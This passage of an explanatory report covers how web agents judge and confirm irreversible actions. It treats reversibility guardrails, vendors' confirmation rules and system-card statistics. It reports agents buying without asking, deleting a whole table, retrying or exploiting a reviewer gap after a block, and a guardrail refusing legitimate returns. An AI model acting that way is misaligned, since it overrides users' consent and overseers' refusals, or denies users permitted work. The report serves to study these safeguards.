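| With the test run in a second tab | 60.0% |

Detecting lasting changes affected task completion only when the agent also used that information to decide what to do next. None of the reported figures measures how much damage was avoided.

### Searching for an undo sequence

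In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. A guardrail can search for such a sequence and treat failure to find one as a warning. Kang and colleagues used this idea to build POLAR for agents that call named tools.

A person first writes rules for how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each rule has a weight w between 0 and 1 that expresses the person's confidence in it.

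| Relation between the action and its undo | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| Another tool reverses it if a condition holds now | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool makes up for it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made. It works backwards through the proposed calls, looks up an undo for each, and checks any conditions against that state. The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

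φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, ..., φₙ)

Suppose an agent wants to make two changes: one with an exact inverse and a weight of 1, and a booking that it can cancel with a loss of 0.10, under a rule with a weight of 0.95. The scores are 1 and 0.855, so φ is 0.855. POLAR refuses anything below 0.80, so the changes pass. If the agent adds an email to an outsider, φ falls to 0 and POLAR gives the email as the reason. This is more useful to a user than a bare HIGH label, but the sequence is only a hypothesis, because POLAR never runs it.

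Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, and planned 150 runs for each combination of model and part. The average task score, from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. The two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12 on those tasks, and one of them lost 0.24 on retail tasks.

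The retail losses probably come from refusing customers' requests. POLAR's rules treat the return of a delivered item as an outside effect, which scores 0, so it blocked returns 150 times for one model alone. Although a return undoes a customer's purchase, the return itself, judged separately, is an action the agent can't undo.

A further experiment casts doubt on the airline gains. The researchers removed every rule except those for exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. A guardrail that ignored reversibility would apparently have done as well, perhaps because weak agents make so many wrong changes that refusing all changes helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal, and that task scores don't measure harm prevented.

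*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) accounts for cost and chance, which a simple search leaves out. It tests whether the agent can reverse an action within a fixed budget, even in the worst case. If a cancellation form fails half the time, an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually, after two attempts on average, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it. The paper proposes that an agent consult a person when it can't find an undo with an acceptable worst-case cost. Adding an item to a cart would pass this test, but placing an order with an expensive return process might not.

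### Learning from experience

An agent can also learn which actions are reversible, so no one has to write rules. Kang and colleagues trace this approach to reinforcement learning, where two examples predate today's web agents.

In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent both to do its task and to return to its starting state. Learning to return also produces an estimate, for each state, of how well the agent could get back from there. The agent can avoid states with low values. On a photo site, a state with an album in the recycle bin would get a high value and a state with the album purged would get a low one, but only after the agent had tried to recover albums and sometimes failed.

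*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) uses a precedence estimator, which takes two states and estimates the probability that one comes before the other. It needs no human labels because the order is already in the recordings. If a site's language sometimes changes from English to German and sometimes from German to English, the probability is near 0.5, which suggests that users can switch back. If an album never reappears after it is purged, the probability that the state with the album comes first is near 1, which suggests a one-way change.

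A web agent could learn which actions can be undone from the order of events in recordings of ordinary browsing, without deleting anything itself. But that order also reflects habit. If almost nobody switches a profile back from public to private, the change will look permanent even though one click undoes it. An action can also look more reversible than it is. If a user posts a comment, deletes it and posts it again, the sequence looks reversible, but the people who read the first version still remember it.

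### Hidden terms and actions nobody can rehearse

The annotators in the phone study often disagreed about reversibility, which limits how well human labels can measure the accuracy of these predictions. More training on the same labels could teach a model to imitate the annotators without improving its predictions of what a site will do.

The page sometimes doesn't show whether an action can be undone. Suppose 100 hotel pages have the same "Book now" button and give their cancellation terms elsewhere, and 70 of the hotels offer refunds. A classifier that sees only these pages can do no better than answer "refundable" every time. It would be 70% accurate but miss all 30 nonrefundable bookings. A larger model wouldn't help, but opening the cancellation terms would, and doing so is usually safe.

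A correct prediction can also go out of date. An agent may correctly predict that it can restore a file, then be unable to because a colleague has since edited it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation.

Predictions about irreversible actions are the hardest to check, because the obvious test is to perform the action. WebGuard's annotators performed some actions on live sites, but only when they couldn't determine the label another way. Testing on a copy of the site avoids real damage, provided a copy exists and behaves like the original.

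On a live site, an agent can sometimes test an action on something worthless. It could create an empty album, click "Remove" and look for a way to restore it. If the album turns up in a recycle bin, the agent has evidence that removal can be undone, which the button's label alone doesn't provide. It still won't know whether removing "Summer" would email the other ten people.

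## What deployed products ask before they act

The makers of web agents write rules for kinds of action because no company can test what every button on the web does. Under these rules, an agent may act without asking, ask for confirmation, hand control back to the user, or refuse. When it asks for confirmation, it pauses until the user approves or rejects the specific action it proposes. When it hands control back, the user performs the step, such as typing a password, and the agent then continues.

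OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed rules and revise them often. Rules given here without a date were in force in late 2026. The rules describe how a product is meant to behave, which can differ from what it does. In the test with a counterfeit Walmart site, for example, Perplexity's Comet sometimes paid for the watch without asking.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released a web agent called Operator in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by their potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator was meant to ask before it completed any action that changed something in the world, such as buying a product or sending an email, even if the user had just requested it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label. Operator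 selects the emails and asks whether to go ahead.

Operator was also supposed to refuse some tasks altogether, including stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. It refused 94% of artificial test requests for such tasks.

OpenAI added Watch Mode on certain websites, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they came back. A confirmation stops the agent before a particular step, while Watch Mode only ensures that someone is there to notice a mistake. That helps when an agent spends a minute filling in the wrong form, but not much when it sends an email with one click.

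ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, absorbed Operator and kept most of its rules. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, lists confirmations for "high-impact actions", refusals, and Watch Mode on certain sites. When a task required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take over its browser, and it captured no screenshots while the user was in control. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside description in the AI Agent Index, says that the agent needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart. It adds that the agent could in some cases continue after asking for feedback and getting none, so not every request for feedback was a confirmation.

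Watch Mode remained for a while in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* said that the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to check that the user was watching. The following month, Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reported that the company planned to discontinue Atlas, with a target date of 9 August. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

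ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. When it launched in July 2026, it could only use public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The login rule changed on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user now types the password into a secure form that the model can't see, and the agent can use the signed-in session for later tasks until it expires.

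By about October, OpenAI had also replaced the ban on payments with a confirmation request. ChatGPT asks in the chat before an action that could be hard to reverse, or that could create "a financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment". OpenAI's examples are confirming a booking and making a payment. The cloud browser has no Watch Mode, which would make little sense when the agent keeps working after the user closes the computer. The user no longer has to watch the agent, so mistakes between confirmations are more likely to go unnoticed.

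Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* describes a trial of the cloud browser in which the agent paused at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated browsers out, asked whether it should complete the test, and then did so. In the trial described in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but he couldn't because the screen had frozen, so handing back control did not work as a safeguard.

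### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". A dot takes on continuing responsibilities instead of a single task, so it may act when its user isn't thinking about it. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls: Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

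Purchases have a stricter procedure. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released for dots on 13 November, gives the shop a substitute for the card number and hides the real one from the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). A scan is a stronger safeguard than a "yes" in the chat because the model can't supply the user's fingerprint, but it might misread an ambiguous reply as approval.

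OpenAI doesn't regard this procedure as permanent, and Steele quotes it as expecting users to delegate more of the purchase over time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan, with Wallet for those in the United States. Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. In July the cloud browser had to stop at every login and every payment. Less than five months later, OpenAI had an agent that could log in and pay, with the user's approval for each payment.

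### The consent rules for developers

OpenAI's most precise rules are for other companies' agents. In its guide for developers who connect a model to a browser or desktop, OpenAI sorts actions into three levels.

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| The agent asks every time | Deleting data; changing permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as API keys; solving a CAPTCHA; installing or running new software; sending, posting or submitting something for the user; subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications; confirming a payment; changing system settings such as a VPN; medical care |
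| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting a browser's permission prompts; passing an age check; accepting a site's "are you sure?" warnings; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering code the model wrote; sharing specific sensitive data |

If permission for something on the third level is missing or unclear, the agent should ask just before it acts.

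The levels can overlap. A site's "are you sure?" box is on the third level, but clicking "Yes" in it is often the step that carries out a deletion, which is on the second. The stricter level presumably applies, because otherwise a user who wrote "accept any warnings" would also have approved every deletion.

OpenAI wants the agent to do as much safe work as it can and then ask immediately before the risky step, explaining the action, the risk, and how it will use the data or make the change. If the agent asked at the start of a task, it would be asking about a recipient or a price it doesn't yet know.

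Sensitive data is the exception. OpenAI counts typing it into a form as transmission, so the agent has to ask before filling in the field, not just before submitting the form. The agent also has to ask before opening a web address that contains such data. OpenAI's definition of sensitive data includes contact information, browsing history and precise location, as well as passwords and medical records.

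Under these rules, even a dinner reservation can require two approvals. Suppose a user asks for a table for two on Friday and doesn't mention a phone number. The agent can search and choose 19:30 by itself, but it has to ask before it types the user's number into the contact form. It has to ask again before it clicks the confirm button, because that submits something on the user's behalf. If the user had written "give them my mobile number", the agent could skip the first question.

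The agent may also combine the two questions, because OpenAI allows it to group risky actions that are imminent and well defined. It cannot include steps that are still unclear, such as a deposit the restaurant might request on the next page.

The agent places the ten-minute hold when it chooses 19:30. If it asks the user only after that, a user who takes fifteen minutes to answer may find the table gone.

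The guide also says that when a model requests several actions at once, the harness should check permissions first and stop before the first action that needs confirmation. Scripts are harder to control, since a single script can click through an entire checkout. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put the checks into the functions that the script calls. Its sample program asks for approval before running each script, though a user who sees forty lines of code is unlikely to spot the one that submits an order. OpenAI presents this approval step only as a cautious demonstration.

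If the user declines, the harness must not perform the action, and it must report to the model which steps ran and which didn't. Otherwise the model might go on to arrange delivery for an order that was never placed.

Only the user can give permission. OpenAI tells developers not to trust text from websites, emails and documents, even if the user pasted it into the request. A web page displaying "The account owner has approved this transfer" therefore doesn't count as permission, and neither does the model's own request to act.

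All of this is advice to developers, who have to write the checks when they build an agent on OpenAI's models. The guide doesn't show how many have done so.

### Three kinds of permission in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has separate settings for websites, individual actions and connected apps. In the cloud browser, it asks by default before opening any new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Whichever option they choose, ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a consequential action.

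OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists the actions that need confirmation in the app's built-in browser: sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages. The help page covers tools that some sites offer through WebMCP, but OpenAI says these follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks, so the list probably applies to ordinary clicking too.

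ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, "even if you previously approved the website or task". The developer guide is less strict and lets an agent rely on consent in the original request if that consent was specific enough.

Connected apps, such as an email account linked directly to ChatGPT, have a third set of rules. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

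- Always ask, even before reading.
- Read freely, but ask before making changes.
- Carry out low-risk actions without asking.
- Carry out all supported actions without asking. OpenAI offers this only for some individual apps and accounts, and labels it as an elevated risk.

An action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples range from making a purchase to editing a record.

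ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser if the app can do the job, and the user doesn't choose between them. The same email could therefore require confirmation if the agent sends it through a webmail page, but not if the agent uses an app that the user has set to allow everything.

### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser. When Anthropic began testing it in August 2025, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. The current rules depend on which of three modes the user has chosen, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

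**Manually approve.** This mode works differently depending on which side panel the user talks to Claude in. In the newer panel, part of a product called Cowork, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow all actions on the website, or deny it. In the classic panel, Claude first presents a plan that describes its approach and lists the websites it will use. Once the user approves, Claude works within the plan and asks again before leaving it or taking certain sensitive actions. Anthropic described only the plan in an earlier version of the guide.

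With **Automatically approve**, Claude keeps working while a safety check reviews each action before it runs. The check looks for problems such as instructions planted by an attacker or attempts to leak data. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. This is the default in the Cowork panel, which Max and Team subscribers already have and Pro subscribers are getting. Enterprise customers get it once an administrator turns Cowork on.

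In **Skip all approvals** mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic recommends this mode only if the user completely trusts every site, file and app involved.

Some rules hold in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. It may not make purchases, create accounts, trade investments or delete anything permanently. The permission requirement is hard to reconcile with the guide's statement that Claude never pauses to ask in the third mode. Presumably the actions that need explicit permission are exceptions.

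Anthropic's pages also contradict each other. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data, while the permissions guide allows it with the user's consent. A user would therefore have to test whether Claude will type an address into a form. The safety page also holds users responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them, although the permissions guide says Claude can't make any.

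Since August 2025, purchasing has gone from requiring confirmation to being banned, while Claude still asks before sharing personal data. Publishing no longer has a named rule, and neither posts nor messages are on the list of actions that always need permission or the list of prohibited ones. In the newer panel's default mode, Claude can therefore send an email without asking if the email passes the safety check.

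For Claude's built-in browser, which has the same safeguards, Anthropic says the checks compare what Claude is doing with what the user asked for. They should stop an email prompted by an attacker's hidden text, but are less likely to stop one that the user requested but that quotes the wrong price. Anthropic seems aware of this gap, since it advises users to stay close, or return to manual approval, for work that involves money, important files or "messages sent as you".

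The rule for financial sites has become looser. Anthropic blocked them during the 2025 test, and Claude now asks for permission before opening one.

### Google and Microsoft

Google set out its rules for Gemini's agent in Chrome in December 2025. The agent would ask the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before signing in with a saved password. It would also pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, and either ask for permission or leave the step to the user.

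Google partly decides for developers which actions need confirmation. When its computer-use model came out in October 2025, the model could mark a proposed action as requiring confirmation, and Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing the request. OpenAI's guide instead lists such actions and leaves developers to recognise them.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can work in the user's own Edge browser, where Microsoft says it has exactly the same access to websites as the user. Cowork can therefore start with access to every account that is already open, whereas OpenAI's cloud browser starts with none, and the user decides about each account by signing in. If Cowork needs an address or a confirmation code, it asks in the chat, but for a login it switches the user to the browser.

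### Six actions in current products

The next table compares the published rules for six actions. "General rule" means the company promises to ask before consequential actions but doesn't name the specific action.

| Product | Purchase | Message | Post | Delete | Change access | Log in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's browsers | Asks | Asks | General rule | Asks | Asks | The user signs in |
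| OpenAI's guide for developers | Asks every time | Asks every time | Asks every time | Asks every time | Asks every time | Permission in the request is enough |
| Gemini in Chrome (December 2025) | Asks or hands over | Asks or hands over | General rule | General rule | General rule | Asks before using a saved password |
| Claude in Chrome, manual (Cowork panel) | Refuses | Asks | Asks | Asks; refuses if permanent | Asks | Asks before entering sensitive data |
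| Claude in Chrome, automatic | Refuses | Safety check decides | Safety check decides | Safety check decides; refuses if permanent | Asks | Asks before entering sensitive data |
| Claude in Chrome, skip | Refuses | Acts freely | Acts freely | Acts freely; refuses if permanent | Asks | Asks before entering sensitive data |

The companies differ most on messages. Given the same request to email a client, ChatGPT could ask the user first, while Claude could run an automatic check in its default mode and no check in its most permissive one. Claude is stricter about purchases. It refuses to buy even a $20 book that could be returned, although it can send an irreversible email when its approvals are switched off.

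### What the rules track

The products handle **money** most consistently. Every product in the table asks before making a purchase, hands it over to the user, or refuses to make it, and the published rules make no exception for small amounts or generous return policies. These rules are easy to apply because payment pages are easy to recognise, and they protect users from losses they might have to bear themselves.

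Products may ask about **disclosure** even earlier, before the agent has submitted anything. This timing makes sense because no later action can undo a disclosure.

Reversibility appears in OpenAI's general wording but has less influence on its lists. The developer guide requires an agent to ask right before it unsubscribes from notifications, which the user can normally reverse with one click. But it allows an agent to upload a file with advance permission, even though someone may read the file before the user can take it down. Anthropic applies the distinction directly only in its ban on permanent deletion, but its examples there include "deleting emails", which in Gmail only moves them to the trash.

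OpenAI's guide covers effects on other people mainly when the agent speaks for the user. It mentions "representing the user to a third party", which includes a client email, a restaurant review and a tip to the police. Its rules on sharing settings also cover many cases, such as removing a colleague from a folder. But an agent can affect people without representing the user or changing anyone's access. Holding a restaurant table for ten minutes, or opening thirty messages on a service that sends read receipts, doesn't clearly fit any category in the guide.

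Shared documents are a more serious gap. OpenAI suggests using site tools to edit a document or a shared whiteboard, but editing isn't among the sensitive actions it names for the browser. Colleagues may see each sentence as the agent types it. The app settings come closer to covering this case, because editing a file can count there as an action that needs review.

Changes to the user's own settings and records are easy to overlook too. When OpenAI tested Operator before release, the mistakes OpenAI considered partly irreversible or possibly severe included removing email labels in bulk and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. Under the current developer guide, the agent would have to ask before removing labels only if that counts as deleting data, and before setting the reminder only if that counts as medical care. Neither mistake cost money or sent anything to another person,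 but the wrong reminder date could make the user miss a dose.

Most of these rules sort actions by type, which makes them easy to write and explain. Like other labels written in advance, they treat trivial and serious cases of the same action alike. OpenAI's phrase "hard to reverse" avoids this problem, but only if the model correctly predicts whether an action can be undone.

### Approving an action, a plan or a site

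Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the three newest enquiries in a webmail account. The agent takes 20 actions: 14 to find and read the messages, three to type the replies and three to click "Send". The replies contain no sensitive data, and the user is already signed in. How many questions the agent asks depends on what the user approves.

| What the user approves | Questions | What the user can know when answering |
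|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20 | The exact next step |
| Each risky action | 3 | The recipient and the finished text |
| The plan | 1 | The sites and the intended approach |
| The site | 1 | The web address |

Either of the first two arrangements lets the user catch a reply addressed to the wrong client. Asking before every click adds little protection here, since the other 17 actions are reading and drafting, and it makes the user more likely to stop paying attention.

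A user approving a plan can't catch a wrong email address, because the agent hasn't written the email yet. Nor can they catch anything else that appears only during the task, such as a $15 charge for each guest who doesn't show up. In Claude's classic panel, Claude is meant to ask before deviating from the plan, but "book a table for Friday" doesn't clearly exclude a table with a cancellation fee.

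A plan shows the total number of actions, which separate confirmations hide. If an agent is going to ask 60 restaurants for the same reservation, each message looks harmless by itself, and a user might approve the first ten before wondering how many are left. A plan that reads "write to 60 restaurants" would show the user the problem before any restaurant received a message.

Site approval is the least useful kind of approval for separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, because a single webmail site lets an agent read, archive, send and permanently delete messages. It mainly protects the user from the site itself, which might imitate a bank or contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. Asking once per site is reasonable for that purpose.

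Problems arise when approving a site also counts as approving actions on it. OpenAI keeps the two separate. In Claude's manual mode, if a user grants lasting permission for a website, Claude still asks about downloads, sensitive information and authorizations, but can take other actions there without asking each time. This avoids many unnecessary questions on a news site, but on a webmail site those other actions could include sending an email.

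Some approvals are broader still. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate programs on a Mac. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex asks before using each app, but the user can choose "Always allow". For a browser, that choice covers every website where the user is signed in. OpenAI says only that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, a weaker promise than it makes for ChatGPT.

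An agent could also combine the approaches by showing a plan when a task involves many messages or several sites, then asking again at each committing step. Under OpenAI's rule on grouping, once the three replies are written, the agent can show all the recipients and texts together and ask once instead of three times. The user then knows as much as with separate confirmations, provided the agent changes nothing between the user's answer and the last click on "Send".

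## How well asking the user works

A confirmation prevents a harmful mistake only if the agent asks, the user notices what is wrong, and refusing keeps the harm from happening. These chances multiply:

share of mistakes prevented = chance the agent asks × chance the user notices × chance the refusal works

If the chances are 93%, 70% and 95%, confirmations prevent about 62% of harmful mistakes. An agent that always asked would raise this only to 66.5%, while a user who noticed 90% of mistakes would raise it from 62% to about 80%. The 93% matches OpenAI's tests of a 2026 model. The other two figures are only illustrations, because developers have published far more about whether agents ask than about what happens next.

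### Whether the agent asks

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five, which included an email to the wrong person and a wrong food order, were partly irreversible or possibly severe.

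OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before risky actions and tested it on 607 tasks. It asked in 92% of the cases that required confirmation (its confirmation recall). OpenAI (2025) reports that a later version, built on the o3 model, reached 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for Operator's successor, reports an overall recall of 91.0%. OpenAI calls this an underimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. For the most serious actions, recall was 100% for permission changes and financial transactions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

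The 2026 figures come from a different, improved version of the test, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card also describes a change in training. Earlier models had a single confirmation policy trained into them, while newer ones read the policy in their instructions, so OpenAI can revise it without retraining. The next table adds results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

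| Model | Test | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Overall (2025) or general (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | 2025 | No figure | No figure | 92% |
| Operator, o3 version | 2025 | 100% | No figure | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
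| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The figures show no clear trend. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1% when OpenAI reported their results again alongside ChatGPT agent's. Even 98% recall is uncomfortably low for payments, because the agent fails to ask the user about one in every fifty that need confirmation.

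Recall also doesn't measure needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI checks for these separately, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI looks for there.

Outside these tests, agents do fail to ask. On the counterfeit Walmart site, Comet sometimes bought the watch without pausing for approval. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an example from Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and it deletes the entire database table. The agent had misunderstood the request, so it probably saw no reason to ask.

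OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes rather than questions. OpenAI put models into realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model once without the confirmation policy and once with it, as in normal use.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
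|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of its data leaks, and it didn't reduce Astra's leaks at all. A model that fails to detect a disclosure is unlikely to ask about it. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use, but comparing the columns is still informative. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so using the more careful model helped more here than adding a rule about asking.

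### Whether the user notices

OpenAI's recall tests end when the agent asks for confirmation, so they don't measure whether users catch mistakes. The Operator card says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't explain the calculation. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown to get that reduction, even if every refusal prevented the mistake. That seems optimistic for users who have already approved several actions.

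Approval fatigue is the tendency of users to approve requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones. The best data on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users would approve 93% of proposed actions if 7% were bad and they refused exactly those, or if 20% were bad and they caught only about a third of them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many of those errors users refuse.

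Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible for programming, where users can run the code, compare versions and undo a bad edit. But this kind of monitoring, like Watch Mode, gives little protection against a message that a web agent sends with one click. Anthropic notes that interruptions may also have risen because experienced users take on harder work that needs more of their input.

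People seem to oversee agents less as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from businesses and developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a human as involved when none was.

Data from the same study support asking less often. Of 998,481 sampled tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times per 1,000 calls, few enough for a person to read each request. But Claude assigned these labels, and nobody checked the underlying records by hand. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, and a web agent that answers email all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

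The wording of the question matters too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want approval requests to name the specific action and its key details, so that the user authorises something concrete. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator names the recipient and purpose of an email it has drafted, then asks whether to send it. The user can check the recipient from the question itself, but would have to open the draft to find a wrong price in the third paragraph.

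An agent's summary can also hide the agent's mistake. If the agent misreads a page and thinks a ticket is refundable, it will probably describe the ticket that way when it asks the user. The user has a better chance of noticing the error if the harness also shows the shop's own wording about refunds.

### Whether a refusal prevents the harm

A user's refusal can't prevent harm that has already happened, for example if the agent asks only after typing a phone number into a form. Refusing can also cause a loss when the proposed action was right, such as renewing an account an hour before the site deletes it.

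The agent also has to accept the answer. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a similar test, in which an automatic reviewer refuses instead of a user. Each run begins just after the reviewer has blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In a slightly updated version of the test, Sol's rate was 7.3%.

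Models were less likely to stop at obstacles in the software itself, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI tested the models without its other safeguards.

A harness can enforce a user's refusal by not performing the blocked click, but it may not detect a different route to the same result. For example, if the user refuses to let an agent email a price list to a supplier, the agent might instead paste the list into a document that the supplier can open, which a check that looks only for emails would miss.

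### A rule for when to ask

The decision to ask depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the proposed action is a mistake
- q, the chance that the user catches the mistake if asked
- L, the loss that nobody can recover afterwards
- C, the cost of interrupting the user

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user misses a share 1 − q of the mistakes, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost C. Asking is better when

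p × L > p × (1 − q) × L + C

which simplifies to

p × q × L > C

Suppose an agent picks the wrong ticket 2% of the time, the user catches 70% of such errors when asked, and an interruption costs $0.50, roughly a minute of time at $30 an hour. For a $200 non-refundable ticket, asking saves 0.02 × 0.70 × $200 = $2.80 on average, which is more than $0.50, so the agent should ask. If the ticket can be refunded for a $10 fee, asking saves only $0.14, so the agent should buy it and tell the user afterwards.

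With these numbers, the agent should ask the user whenever the unrecoverable loss, rather than the price, could exceed about $36, since $0.50 / (0.02 × 0.70) = $35.71.

The rule assumes that a refusal always works. If it works with probability r, the left side becomes p × q × r × L. The rule also assumes that users never refuse a correct action. Such refusals would make asking less worthwhile.

Approval fatigue makes C larger than the value of the time the user loses. Suppose the agent adds nine trivial questions, each with $1 at stake, and the user's chance of catching an error falls from 70% to 40%. The nine questions take $4.50 worth of the user's time and save about $0.07. They also reduce the value of the question about the non-refundable ticket from $2.80 to $1.60. Each trivial question therefore costs about $0.63 instead of $0.50, and would cost more if the user had several important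 decisions that day.

None of these inputs is easy to measure, and q is probably the hardest. But asking about the non-refundable ticket is worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. If the agent picked the wrong ticket only 0.4% of the time, a fifth of the assumed rate, asking would still save $0.56.

### Adding other people's losses

So far, L has covered only the user. If a mistake would also cost other people T, and the user gives their losses a weight w, the agent should ask when

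p × q × (L + w × T) > C

Suppose a restaurant booking puts $10 of the user's money at stake, and a booking for the wrong evening would leave a table empty and cost the restaurant $60. If the agent counts only the user's loss, asking saves $0.14, which is too little to justify asking. If it also counts the restaurant's loss in full, asking saves $0.98, and it should ask. The agent should ask whenever w, the weight on the restaurant's loss, is above about 0.43. This weight plays the same role as the caring coefficient in an impact penalty, and the user or the product's designer has to choose it.

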